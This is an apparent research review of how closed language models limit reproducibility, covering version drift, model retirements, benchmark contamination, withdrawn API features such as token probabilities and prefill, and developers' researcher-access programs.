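Interviewees can describe projects they considered and dropped, but not projects that never occurred to them. A student who has only used models through an API may think mainly of prompting experiments, and then truthfully report that access has never been a problem. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), an interview study of 36 graduate students who use language models, similarly acknowledges that interviews capture only what people can consciously articulate.

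Counting dropped projects can also overstate the harm from limited access. The lab that chose other projects presumably learned something from them, so it lost only the difference in value between the work it did and the work it gave up. Bucknall and Trager did not try to measure that difference, and asking researchers to estimate it might not help much. METR (2026) considers respondents' difficulty with complex quantitative questions the most serious problem with surveys, and its own survey asked people only how much AI tools had improved their work. A researcher asked about a dropped project would have to estimate the value of results that nobody produced.

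## Whether findings on closed models can be reproduced and explained

Other researchers can repeat an experiment on a language model only if they can run the same model, and they can explain the result only if they know what produced the answers. Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models often prevent both. The model may change or disappear, its answers may depend on hidden software around it, and the developer withholds information that researchers need.

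Suppose a team gives closed models A and B the same 500 programming problems. A solves 400 (80%) and B solves 370 (74%). The gap is about 2.3 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of problems. The team concludes that A is better at programming and credits its developer's training method.

### Models that change

A second team that repeats the test a year later needs the same A and B. But developers often sell a model under a general name that points to whichever version is current. GPT-4o had three dated versions when Michaelov and colleagues wrote, and the default could change with each release.

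Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, measured how updates changed GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 by giving the March and June 2023 versions of each model several tasks. One task had 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, with half the numbers prime and half composite. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which in March had raised GPT-4's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version of GPT-4 skipped the reasoning and answered only yes or no, so the instruction made almost no difference.

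Many readers took the study as evidence that GPT-4 had become less able. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, objected that this confuses ability with behavior. A model gains most of its abilities in pretraining, which developers do not repeat, and later, cheaper fine-tuning affects which abilities it displays. The study's first version had tested only primes, on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The newsletter article added a test on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so both versions seemed to be guessing.

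The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised version of the study that includes composite numbers, but they don't settle the dispute. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random. By a rough calculation, 19 in 20 of those have a factor below 30, and many are even or multiples of five. The critics had excluded numbers with such small factors. The March version could therefore do well on Chen and colleagues' composites and badly on the critics'. The dispute matters less to someone repeating an experiment, because the same prompt gives a different result either way. The critics themselves warned that changes in behavior make research through these APIs hard to reproduce.

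Developers' main answer is to offer dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed. The drift study doesn't count against this, since it compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered separately. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested whether a model stays the same while its name does. They monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint here is one model as offered by one provider) for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They then compared each day's results with the next day's:

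S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i on the two days, and n is the number of different tokens returned. If S is 1, token probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models and none of which were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, but the rate of change was also higher for providers of these models. They averaged about one change per endpoint per year, compared with about one every four years at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure. When the researchers asked about some of the changes, the hosts Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and the host Fireworks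 did not reply.

The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. It also requires token probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter returned. It can't be used on Claude, which doesn't provide them.

Results from Chauvin and colleagues suggest that using an open-weight model through a hosting company often doesn't solve the problem of changing versions, although Michaelov and colleagues write that it does. A researcher who distrusts a host can still download the weights and repeat the test, which is impossible with a closed model.

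The outputs of downloaded models also vary slightly. Computers round off as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the type of processor and how many other requests it is handling. Researchers who run their own copy can at least record the hardware and software. Michaelov and colleagues advise them to publish these details with their code, and to keep a copy of the weights in case the developer removes them.

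Sometimes a developer openly replaces the model behind a name. On October 8, 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use, Google began answering API requests for it with Gemini 3.8 Flash. On September 18 Google wrote that it would keep serving the Gemini 2.5 models until further notice. But on December 1 it began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Google announces these switches, but a researcher's program may keep running after one, so a team that misses the announcement could publish results under the wrong model's name.

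### Models that disappear

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex, its model for writing computer code, three days later. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer science preprints that mentioned Codex in the abstract. Some of these may not have used the model, and the count leaves out papers published elsewhere.

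After an outcry, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep supporting Codex for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. AI Snake Oil complained that OpenAI would decide who counted as a researcher and had promised access only "for a limited period of time". OpenAI's *Deprecations* schedule lists one Codex model a second time, with a shutdown date of January 4, 2024, so the extension apparently lasted about nine months.

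OpenAI has since begun retiring models more slowly. In 2023 it kept dated versions for only three months, according to AI Snake Oil, but the March 2023 version of GPT-4 stayed available until March 26, 2026. OpenAI scheduled the June 2023 version to shut down on October 23, 2026. The company gives six months' notice and may now let some customers buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown.

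Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, according to its *Model deprecations*. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's name, and plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. Peer review often takes longer than 60 days, so a model may be retired before researchers can run an extra experiment that a reviewer requests. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, so researchers at least know that something has changed.

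Retiring a model also limits how well others can check old findings. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the model's responses, so anyone can still redo their analysis. But their critics found the problem with the prime numbers by asking the March version of GPT-4 new questions, and nobody can do that through OpenAI's ordinary API now.

Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they are studying, and hopes eventually to make past models available again. In its commitments on model retirement, it promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. But outsiders can't run experiments on stored weights, so repeating a study still depends on Anthropic restoring access.

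Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but has kept this one model available to paying subscribers, and to API users on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit to doing the same for other models, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models served.

A study that nobody can repeat may still be useful. Political scientists can't repeat a poll from an old election, but they learn from it by comparing it with later polls. Similarly, if several generations of closed models show the same bias, the pattern is fairly convincing even after the first of them is no longer available. This helps with broad claims about chatbots, but not with claims about two particular models, like the one made by the team that compared A and B.

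### The software around a model

Even if A and B stay available and unchanged, the team can't be sure that the models themselves caused the gap in scores. A closed product may add a hidden system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), content filters, web search, other tools or unseen reasoning. Michaelov and colleagues cite work by Timo Schick and colleagues in which a system with a calculator did better at arithmetic than the language model alone. In the invented experiment, A might test its programs before answering, while B's filter might block a harmless problem about passwords.

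Hidden instructions can also change while the weights stay the same. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X encountered versions of xAI's Grok with altered system prompts. Chauvin and colleagues report that xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third.

Researchers who have a model's weights can run it without these additions, then add tools one at a time to see what each contributes. Michaelov and colleagues know of no reliable way to do this with a closed product. They suggest that developers could offer the bare model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or let users control everything around it.

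Without such an option, the team can report only that A's service solved more problems than B's. That helps someone choosing between the services, but it doesn't support the claim about the training method. The problem is probably worse in chat apps than in APIs, because API users normally write their own instructions and choose the tools. They still have to trust that the developer has added nothing else.

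### What the answers leave out

The team may also want to know how close B came to solving the 130 problems it failed. B's answers show only that it wrote something other than a correct solution, but with the weights the team could calculate the probability that B would have written a known correct one.

The same difficulty affects research on grammar. Linguists often check whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Asking the model which sentence is grammatical tests a different ability, that of answering questions about language. According to Michaelov and colleagues, asking favors larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, so it may make closed models look better than they are.

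In another of their examples, Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and stuffs an old sweater to use instead. A researcher can test a model's grasp of the physical world by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water" as the stuffing. If the model's first choice is neither word, its answer doesn't show which of the two has the higher probability.

Some closed APIs return the probabilities of a few likely tokens, though developers have restricted this feature. Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that gives the probabilities of words the researcher chooses. Researchers can ask a model to rate its confidence, and Hsiao found these scores useful for grading texts, but they are not guaranteed to reflect the probabilities the model calculates.

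### What each kind of finding requires

Michaelov and colleagues judge closed and open-weight models separately for each research goal:

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Finding a solution that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring how a model performs | Only in principle, if the version stays fixed | Yes |
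| Comparing models | Only in principle, if researchers can also separate the model from the software around it | Yes |
| Explaining behavior from outputs | Only in principle, if the developer also supplies the missing information | Yes |
| Explaining behavior from internals | No | Sometimes; researchers may also need training data or code |

A mathematical proof is an example of a solution that others can check. Michaelov and colleagues consider it reasonable for mathematicians to work on proofs with a closed model. If the model writes its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, other mathematicians can check and improve the result without access to the model. The proof doesn't show how well the model performs, such as how often it would succeed on similar problems.

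Existence proofs also don't depend much on reproducing or explaining a result. A's 400 correct programs show that some system could solve 80% of these problems on the day of the test, however it worked. A single dangerous answer from a popular chatbot can be worth reporting even if nobody can reproduce it. Closed models are also the right choice for research on how chatbots affect people, because they are the ones hundreds of millions of people use.

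For other work, Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use an open-weight model if they can. They want reviewers to reject papers that rely on a closed model without justifying the choice and limiting their conclusions accordingly. They also say that better reported performance is generally not a good enough reason to choose a closed model, because the comparisons behind such reports are unreliable.

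This last point seems too strong when the model is only a tool. A historian who needs accurate transcriptions of old letters can test several services on a sample and pick the best one, without knowing whether its accuracy comes from the model or the surrounding software. The verdicts also apply most clearly to products such as ChatGPT in a browser, which return only text. Using a date-stamped model version through an API that returns some probabilities avoids part of the difficulty.

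### What training data adds

Open weights would let the team rerun both models without hidden prompts or filters. The team still couldn't tell from the weights whether A had been trained on the test problems, which is known as contamination. Developers try to remove exact copies of test questions from their training data, but a model can learn much the same thing from a reworded question.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such questions in the training data of Olmo 3, a fully open model from the nonprofit Ai2. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the pretraining data. They used software to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then found the training texts closest in meaning to each test question. A language model then judged whether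 the closest matches posed the same problem or supplied the idea needed to solve it.

Every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, had at least one reworded duplicate, as did 76% of the harder programming problems from CodeForces. The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported results on ZebraLogic and has since corrected the mistake. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the reworded questions.

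To see whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the MBPP problems. Its accuracy on the other half rose by 7 percentage points. They then mixed reworded questions from the reasoning test MuSR into other training data at a realistic rate, about 4 in every 10,000 items. Accuracy on MuSR questions left out of training rose by 10 to 11 points. The gains mostly did not carry over to related tests, which suggests that the models had learned the style of a benchmark more than a general skill, though the evidence is weaker for MuSR because Olmo 3 scored barely above chance on the related test.

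Contamination of this size could produce A's six-point lead even if A were no better at programming in general. It doesn't follow that Olmo 3's published scores are too high by a similar amount. Spiesberger and colleagues found no MuSR duplicates in the data they searched, so they wrote their own. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), compares matched training runs with and without the contaminated data. Scores on some tests were substantially lower without it, but the model did no better on the math test GSM8K when its training data contained the whole test.

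The weights alone would not have been enough for this search. Without the training data, researchers usually look for signs that a model has memorized a test question, but these methods mostly depend on exact wording and are likely to miss reworded versions. The developers' comparison also required the training code and the ability to repeat part of the training.

Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used the open training data behind Olmo models to study whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on, according to Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026). Snapshots from earlier in training can show when a behavior first appeared, and training runs that differ only in their random starting point can show whether it appears every time.

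## API features that developers have withdrawn or restricted

Between 2024 and late 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic removed or restricted several API features that researchers had used to measure and control language models. They usually applied these changes only to newly released models, so a feature may remain available on an older model until the developer retires that model.

### Token probabilities

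Yu-Chung Hsiao's *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, from September 2026, tracks which models return token probabilities, and for how many alternative tokens:

| Model | Release | Returns token probabilities? | Most alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | No | |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | |
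| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | In some configurations | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | In some configurations | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | No | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No | |
| All Claude models | | No | |

OpenAI has not steadily reduced access to probabilities. The models that returned none, o1 and GPT-5, reason before they answer, while GPT-4.1 does not. Because models return no probabilities when they reason, access depends on whether users can turn reasoning off, as OpenAI still allows on GPT-6.1 Terra.

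It is less clear when Google stopped providing probabilities. Hsiao's table lists Gemini 3.0 Pro as the first model without them, but the main text of the paper gives 3.1 Pro. A developer's post on Google's forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, may explain the difference. It reported that preview versions of both models had returned probabilities through Vertex, Google's cloud service, until requests suddenly began to fail. If the report is correct, Google withdrew the feature from models people were already using, which could have interrupted a study.

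Other users' reports agree with Hsiao about the newer models. A user found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned probabilities but the two newer models did not (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). LossFunctionary pointed out that Google's newer interface had no setting for them (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*). Someone who appeared to be Google staff replied that this was intended. Since December 1, Google has also sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model.

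### Grading an essay without probabilities

Suppose a model grades an essay from 1 to 5, and gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to scores of 3, 4 and 5. A researcher who can see these probabilities needs one request to calculate the expected score:

0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2

A researcher who sees only text gets a single score, most often 4, and has to estimate the average by asking again and again. The variance of the scores is

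0.1 × (3 − 4.2)² + 0.6 × (4 − 4.2)² + 0.3 × (5 − 4.2)² = 0.36

The standard deviation is 0.6, so the standard error after n requests is 0.6/√n. It is 0.06 after 100 requests and 0.03 after 400.

Comparing essays is even harder. If a second essay has an expected score of 4.1 and the same variance, the researcher needs 288 requests for each essay before the gap of 0.1 equals two standard errors. If the API returns the probabilities, one request for each essay is enough.

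Repeated sampling also works only if the software draws answers from the model's full probabilities. A common setting called top-p keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches p. If p is 0.9, the scores 4 and 5 together reach the limit, so the software never returns a 3. The probabilities of 4 and 5 become 2/3 and 1/3, and the average settles at about 4.33 however many requests the researcher makes.

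Token probabilities are less useful for models that reason before answering. If the reasoning ends with a score of 4 for the essay, the probability of "4" as the answer may be close to 1, even though a second run might have ended in a 5. Even a researcher with the weights would have to average over several runs. The essay-grading example therefore fits models that answer immediately, but overstates what researchers lose when a developer restricts token probabilities for a reasoning model.

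### Asking for confidence instead

Hsiao replaces token probabilities with a confidence score that the model gives after being warned about overconfidence and debating with itself. Hsiao compared this method with G-Eval, which calculates an expected score from token probabilities, as in the essay example.

One test used 100 documents, each with 17 machine-written summaries that experts had rated. The experts agreed fairly well on whether a summary was faithful to its source, but much less on whether it included the most relevant content. Where experts disagreed more, G-Eval's match with their ratings fell less than the confidence method's on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but more on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

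Hsiao also checked whether the confidence scores were accurate, using 2,700 items in which models judged whether a source supported a text. A well-calibrated model that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. When asked only for a judgment and a confidence score, the five newer models, which came from all three companies, had an average calibration error of about 11%. The warning and the debate cut that error to about 8% and raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. On five older models, the error fell further, from about 11% to 7%, but accuracy dropped by 1.8 points.

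These are good results for a researcher who only needs to rank texts. However, the model could reason in the debate but gave only a rating in G-Eval, so some of the advantage may come from the reasoning. A confidence score also doesn't show how the model divides its probability among scores of 3, 4 and 5.

Hsiao expected stated confidence to be informative partly because of research on the internals of open-weight models. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can check whether the same explanation holds for GPT or Claude.

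### Sampling settings

Temperature, top-p and top-k (which limits the choice to the k most likely tokens) control how the software samples each token. OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 generally fix temperature and top-p at 1, according to *openai chat completions*, an independent API reference. They also reject a random seed and requests for several answers at once.

Anthropic restricted these settings in stages, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, accepted a temperature or a top-p value but not both. Starting with Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, the API has returned an error if a user changes any of the three settings from its default. The same rule applies to Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and Anthropic warned that code that uses these settings could fail on Haiku 5.5 too.

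Google deprecated the three settings on July 21, 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026). Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, the API ignores them, and Google plans to make future models return an error instead. Ignoring the settings is arguably worse for researchers than returning an error, because a program that sets the temperature to 0 keeps running and the researcher may publish results without knowing that the setting had no effect.

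For more consistent answers, Google suggests writing explicit rules into the system instruction. That may help a business, but it changes the prompt, so a researcher can no longer compare the same prompt at different temperatures. Gemini 3 and later models also lack the setting for requesting several answers at once, according to Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, so estimating the essay's score from 100 answers takes 100 separate requests.

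In *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a developer on Google's forum objected that scientists need exact settings to repeat each other's work, and that safety researchers need to test models across a range of temperatures. The first point seems weaker, because rounding can change an answer even at a temperature of 0, so identical settings don't guarantee identical answers.

The developer was wrong, though, that Gemini was now the only major API without these controls. The comparison listed Claude Opus 4.8 as allowing full control of temperature, but Anthropic had ruled that out when it released the model in May.

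### Prefill

Prefill means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. In Google's example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "Hello world" and the developer starts the reply with "Translation:". Businesses have used prefill mainly to get answers in a fixed format. Researchers can use it to put a model in a situation they choose, for instance by starting a proof with a mistake to see whether the model corrects it.

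In January 2025, Anthropic extended prefill, which lets developers write the start of a model's reply, to requests that use tools. It dropped the feature with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and prefilled requests to Claude Fable 5 return an error. Google began dropping prefill in July 2026, starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and its document *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the same restriction for its cloud service. OpenAI's *Changelog*, which covers its API up to August 2026, records no similar withdrawal.

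Google recommends system instructions or structured outputs, which force an answer into a format the user specifies. Anthropic made structured outputs generally available a week before it released Opus 4.6. System instructions and structured outputs replace prefill well for formatting, but they can't make a model continue from an exact point in its own answer. A researcher can quote a faulty proof in the prompt and ask the model to continue it, but the model may treat a quoted mistake differently from one in its own answer.

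### Reasoning text

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 with an option to show its reasoning step by step. Three months later, the Claude 4 models returned a summary by default, with the full reasoning in encrypted form. Since Opus 4.7, several Claude models have omitted the summary unless the user asks for it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the API never returns that model's raw reasoning.

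Users still send the encrypted reasoning back with each new message so that the model can build on it. In late August 2026, Anthropic began to restrict this too. On several recent models, new accounts get an error if they return the reasoning after changing an earlier message, the system prompt or the tools. The rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that editing earlier messages has legitimate uses. Users can have the affected reasoning removed so that the request goes through. But a researcher can no longer change one earlier message, keep the model's reasoning the same and see how the answer differs.

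Anthropic has also given users less exact control over how long a model reasons. Users could set a token limit on reasoning in earlier models, but with Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 they can only choose among a few levels of effort. Since May 2026 the API has reported how many tokens a model used for reasoning, so researchers can measure the reasoning's length even though they can't read it.

OpenAI's changelog mentions concise summaries of reasoning in GPT-5.2, but no release of the full text.

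### Fine-tuning and evaluation tools

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which it was still expanding in 2025. It added direct preference optimization in December 2024 and reinforcement fine-tuning on May 7, 2025. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. Since July 2, it has also refused jobs from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose the service on January 6, 2027.

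OpenAI customers can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. It has scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to shut down on October 23, 2026. The team that used the API to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals could not start that project today as a new customer. Google still offers fine-tuning on some Gemini models.

OpenAI's Evals platform let customers build and run tests of a model's answers. In October 2025, OpenAI added datasets, tools for grading an agent's steps, and support for testing other companies' models. Eight months later, it announced that it would close the platform. It planned to make existing tests read-only on October 31, 2026, and to shut down the dashboard and API on November 30. OpenAI also published a guide to moving tests to another tool, Promptfoo.

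Anthropic closed an older version of its testing page, the Workbench, on August 17, 2026. The replacement doesn't support saved prompts or evaluations, though users could export theirs before the closure.

Researchers lose much less from these closures than from the end of fine-tuning. They can write a program that sends test questions through the ordinary API and grades the answers, but they can't fine-tune a closed model unless its developer lets them.

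### The reasons developers give

Anthropic has given the clearest reason for a restriction. It says it limits reasoning text to protect its models against unauthorized distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs without permission. It also argues that a model trained this way may gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Anthropic does not give these reasons for its changes to sampling settings or prefill.

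Token probabilities could also help someone copy a model, since they carry more information than the text alone. Google may have withdrawn them for that reason, but the only explanation in the forum threads is the apparent staff member's remark that Google had "streamlined" its new interface.

Google's documentation partly supports the idea that old settings no longer suit new models. *Gemini 3 デベロッパー ガイド*, the Japanese edition of its developer guide, strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 on all Gemini 3 models, whereas adjusting it often helped with earlier ones. But Google's later notice gives no reason for removing the setting altogether, and a setting that works poorly for most customers can still be useful to someone studying how a model behaves.

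Watermarking may also have contributed to the restriction on sampling settings, though Anthropic doesn't give it as a reason. Anthropic adds a hidden statistical mark to text from some models, and it warns that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack the mark if the user changes the sampling settings. Fixed settings would avoid this problem.

Neither Google nor Anthropic explains in these notices why it ended prefill. The developer who complained on Google's forum assumed the reason was safety, since people can misuse prefill to steer a model.

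OpenAI cited "declining usage" when it retired a group of older models, but it gave no reason in its notices on fine-tuning and the Evals platform. The decision to cut off inactive fine-tuning customers first is consistent with low demand, although OpenAI published no usage figures.

A developer's reason for withdrawing or restricting a feature affects researchers' chances of regaining access. A developer worried about copying could make an exception for researchers it trusts, but one that wants to stop maintaining a little-used service has less reason to keep it running for a few academics.

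### What APIs gained

Over the same period, developers added many features for building agents, systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. In March 2025, OpenAI introduced its Responses API with web search, file search and the ability to operate a computer. It later added a tool for running code and, in July 2026, a trial version of a feature that coordinates several agents.

Anthropic added web search and code execution in May 2025. In April 2026 it launched a service that runs Claude as an agent on Anthropic's own systems. Since October, an agent on that service has been able to write a program that directs many other agents. Google offers a similar service built on Gemini.

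Models can also take in far more text. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 have accepted a million tokens at the standard price since March 2026, up from 200,000. For researchers who study agents or long documents, today's APIs are much more useful than those of 2024.

Some newer features partly make up for what researchers lost. Anthropic introduced a half-price service for large batches of requests in October 2024, and has also introduced discounts of up to 90% on repeated input. A researcher who has a model grade the same essay 100 times can use both discounts, but still pays for the model's reasoning in every run.

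## Access programs run by developers and by governments

OpenAI and Anthropic gave researchers more free use of their models while restricting what their APIs reveal. In 2026 both companies offered free or cheap accounts to thousands of scientists. Governments have mostly paid for computing hardware and, in a few cases, for open models. A free account helps a chemist who wants to ask a model questions, but computer scientists studying how a model works internally need its weights and the hardware to run them.

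### What $1,000 in API credits buys

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives up to $1,000 in API credits for research on deploying AI responsibly, its risks and its effects on society. Researchers at universities, other research organizations and nonprofits can apply from any country where OpenAI offers its API. OpenAI particularly wants to support people with little money or institutional backing.

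OpenAI chooses which researchers receive its credits. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the company checks whether a proposal fits the program's priorities and whether the applicant and institution are genuine. It reviews applications every three months and takes another four to six weeks to issue the credits, so an applicant who just misses a review may wait more than four months. The credits expire after 12 months, though researchers can apply again.

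Recipients can spend the credits on any publicly available OpenAI model. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol. A request with 500 tokens in and 500 out therefore costs

500 × $2/1,000,000 + 500 × $10/1,000,000 = $0.006

and $1,000 pays for about 167,000 such requests. That is plenty for most studies that put short questions to a model. Asking 1,000 times about the capital of Australia, to measure how often the model answers "Sydney", would cost $6 at most. Comparing two essays with 288 requests each would cost about $3.50. The grant would not stretch to the project in which GPT-4 wrote more than a million ratings and comments, since a million requests of this size cost $6,000.

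The grant covers far fewer requests when a model reasons at length, because OpenAI bills the reasoning as output. If the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, each request costs $0.056 and the grant covers about 17,900 requests.

Research on agents is even more expensive. An agent that reads a million tokens over many steps and writes 50,000 costs about $2.50 per task, before any discount for repeated input. At that price, the grant pays for 400 runs, which is enough to test one model ten times on each of 40 tasks, but not to compare several models under several conditions.

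A researcher can save money by using GPT-6 Luna, which costs a twentieth as much as GPT-6 Sol, but the results may not hold for OpenAI's stronger models. New customers can't spend the credits on fine-tuning because OpenAI has closed that service to them.

### Free ChatGPT accounts

OpenAI's larger program gives scientists access to its chat product, ChatGPT. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promised free accounts to 100,000 researchers by the end of 2027. Applicants had to work at a degree-granting university with a high level of research activity, prove their affiliation and describe their research. Each successful applicant could invite four colleagues from the same institution.

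By August 10, more than 13,000 applicants had requested up to 65,000 seats in total. OpenAI waitlisted later applicants and held a lottery among eligible applicants for the first 10,000 seats, at least 15% of the number requested.

In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* doubled the target but offered less to each new recipient:

| | July and August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
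| Target | 100,000 researchers | 200,000 researchers |
| Subscription | Roughly equal to ChatGPT Pro | ChatGPT Plus |
| Collaborators per recipient | Up to 4 | Up to 2 |
| Selection | Lottery | First come, first served |
| Size of the round | 10,000 seats | 50,000 grants, for up to 150,000 people |

The July offer lasted a year and was roughly equal to a $200-a-month Pro account, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*. At that price, a year of Pro for 100,000 researchers would be worth $240 million. A year of Plus, which costs $20 a month, would be worth $48 million for 200,000.

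The loss to researchers is probably much smaller than those sums suggest. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026), OpenAI found that most participants in the pilot would have stayed within the limits of Plus, and it wanted to reach more teams. The heaviest users have more to lose, and they tend to give the model harder tasks. In OpenAI's July figures, nearly 7% of requests from the top fifth of users in each field were for tasks that would take a person at least four hours, compared with 3.5% among other researchers.

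Since October, OpenAI has let eligible Pro and Business subscribers, but not Plus subscribers, claim up to $500 a month in API credits, which researchers can use to run experiments. A researcher who pays for Pro and qualifies for the full amount would receive $1,000 in two months, as much as the Researcher Access Program gives in a year.

OpenAI dropped the lottery after feedback from researchers. Taking applicants in order is more predictable, but it favors people who hear about the program early. By mid-November, 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined, according to EconoTimes.

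### Anthropic's credits and seats

Anthropic started its AI for Science program in May 2025. In August 2026, it opened applications to any researcher and offered up to $50,000 in API credits per project, 50 times the limit of OpenAI's program. Under earlier rules, the limit was $20,000 and researchers had six months to spend it. The program had mostly supported biology before August 2026, but Anthropic said it also wanted ambitious projects in other fields that need a lot of computing power.

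Anthropic judges applications on the team's credentials, the likely impact of the research, how useful Claude would be to it, and whether it could help someone cause biological harm. The program's rules exclude unreleased models and fine-tuning.

Since August, Anthropic has also offered 10,000 scientists a discounted team subscription for 12 months. Standard seats are free, and seats with five times the usage cost $15 a month. Only the head of a research group at an accredited university or nonprofit institute can apply, and they can then add group members, up to 25 seats in all. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) lets the company decide who is eligible "in its sole discretion" and end the discount for a group that doesn't use Claude for 90 days.

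Under Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, a graduate student can't get a seat unless the head of the group applies, and companies' researchers can't get one at all. But computer scientists are eligible, and the seats come with API credits that they could use to test Claude. A group receives $20 in credits a month for each standard seat and $100 for each premium one, pooled across the group and capped at $500 a month. Five premium seats cost $75 a month and bring in the maximum credits.

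In October, Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) announced partnerships with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups. By then, the company had supported hundreds of projects. If foundations start distributing credits themselves, Anthropic will have less say over which projects get them, though it will still set the rules for using Claude.

Google has a comparable scheme, the Gemini Academic Program, which has offered university researchers credits and higher usage limits for the ordinary API.

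### Specialist models for vetted users

Some programs give approved users a model that the public can't use. One such model is GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced expanded access for vetted developers and US government partners working on defenses against biological threats. In September, the company opened the model to eligible organizations worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible university labs.

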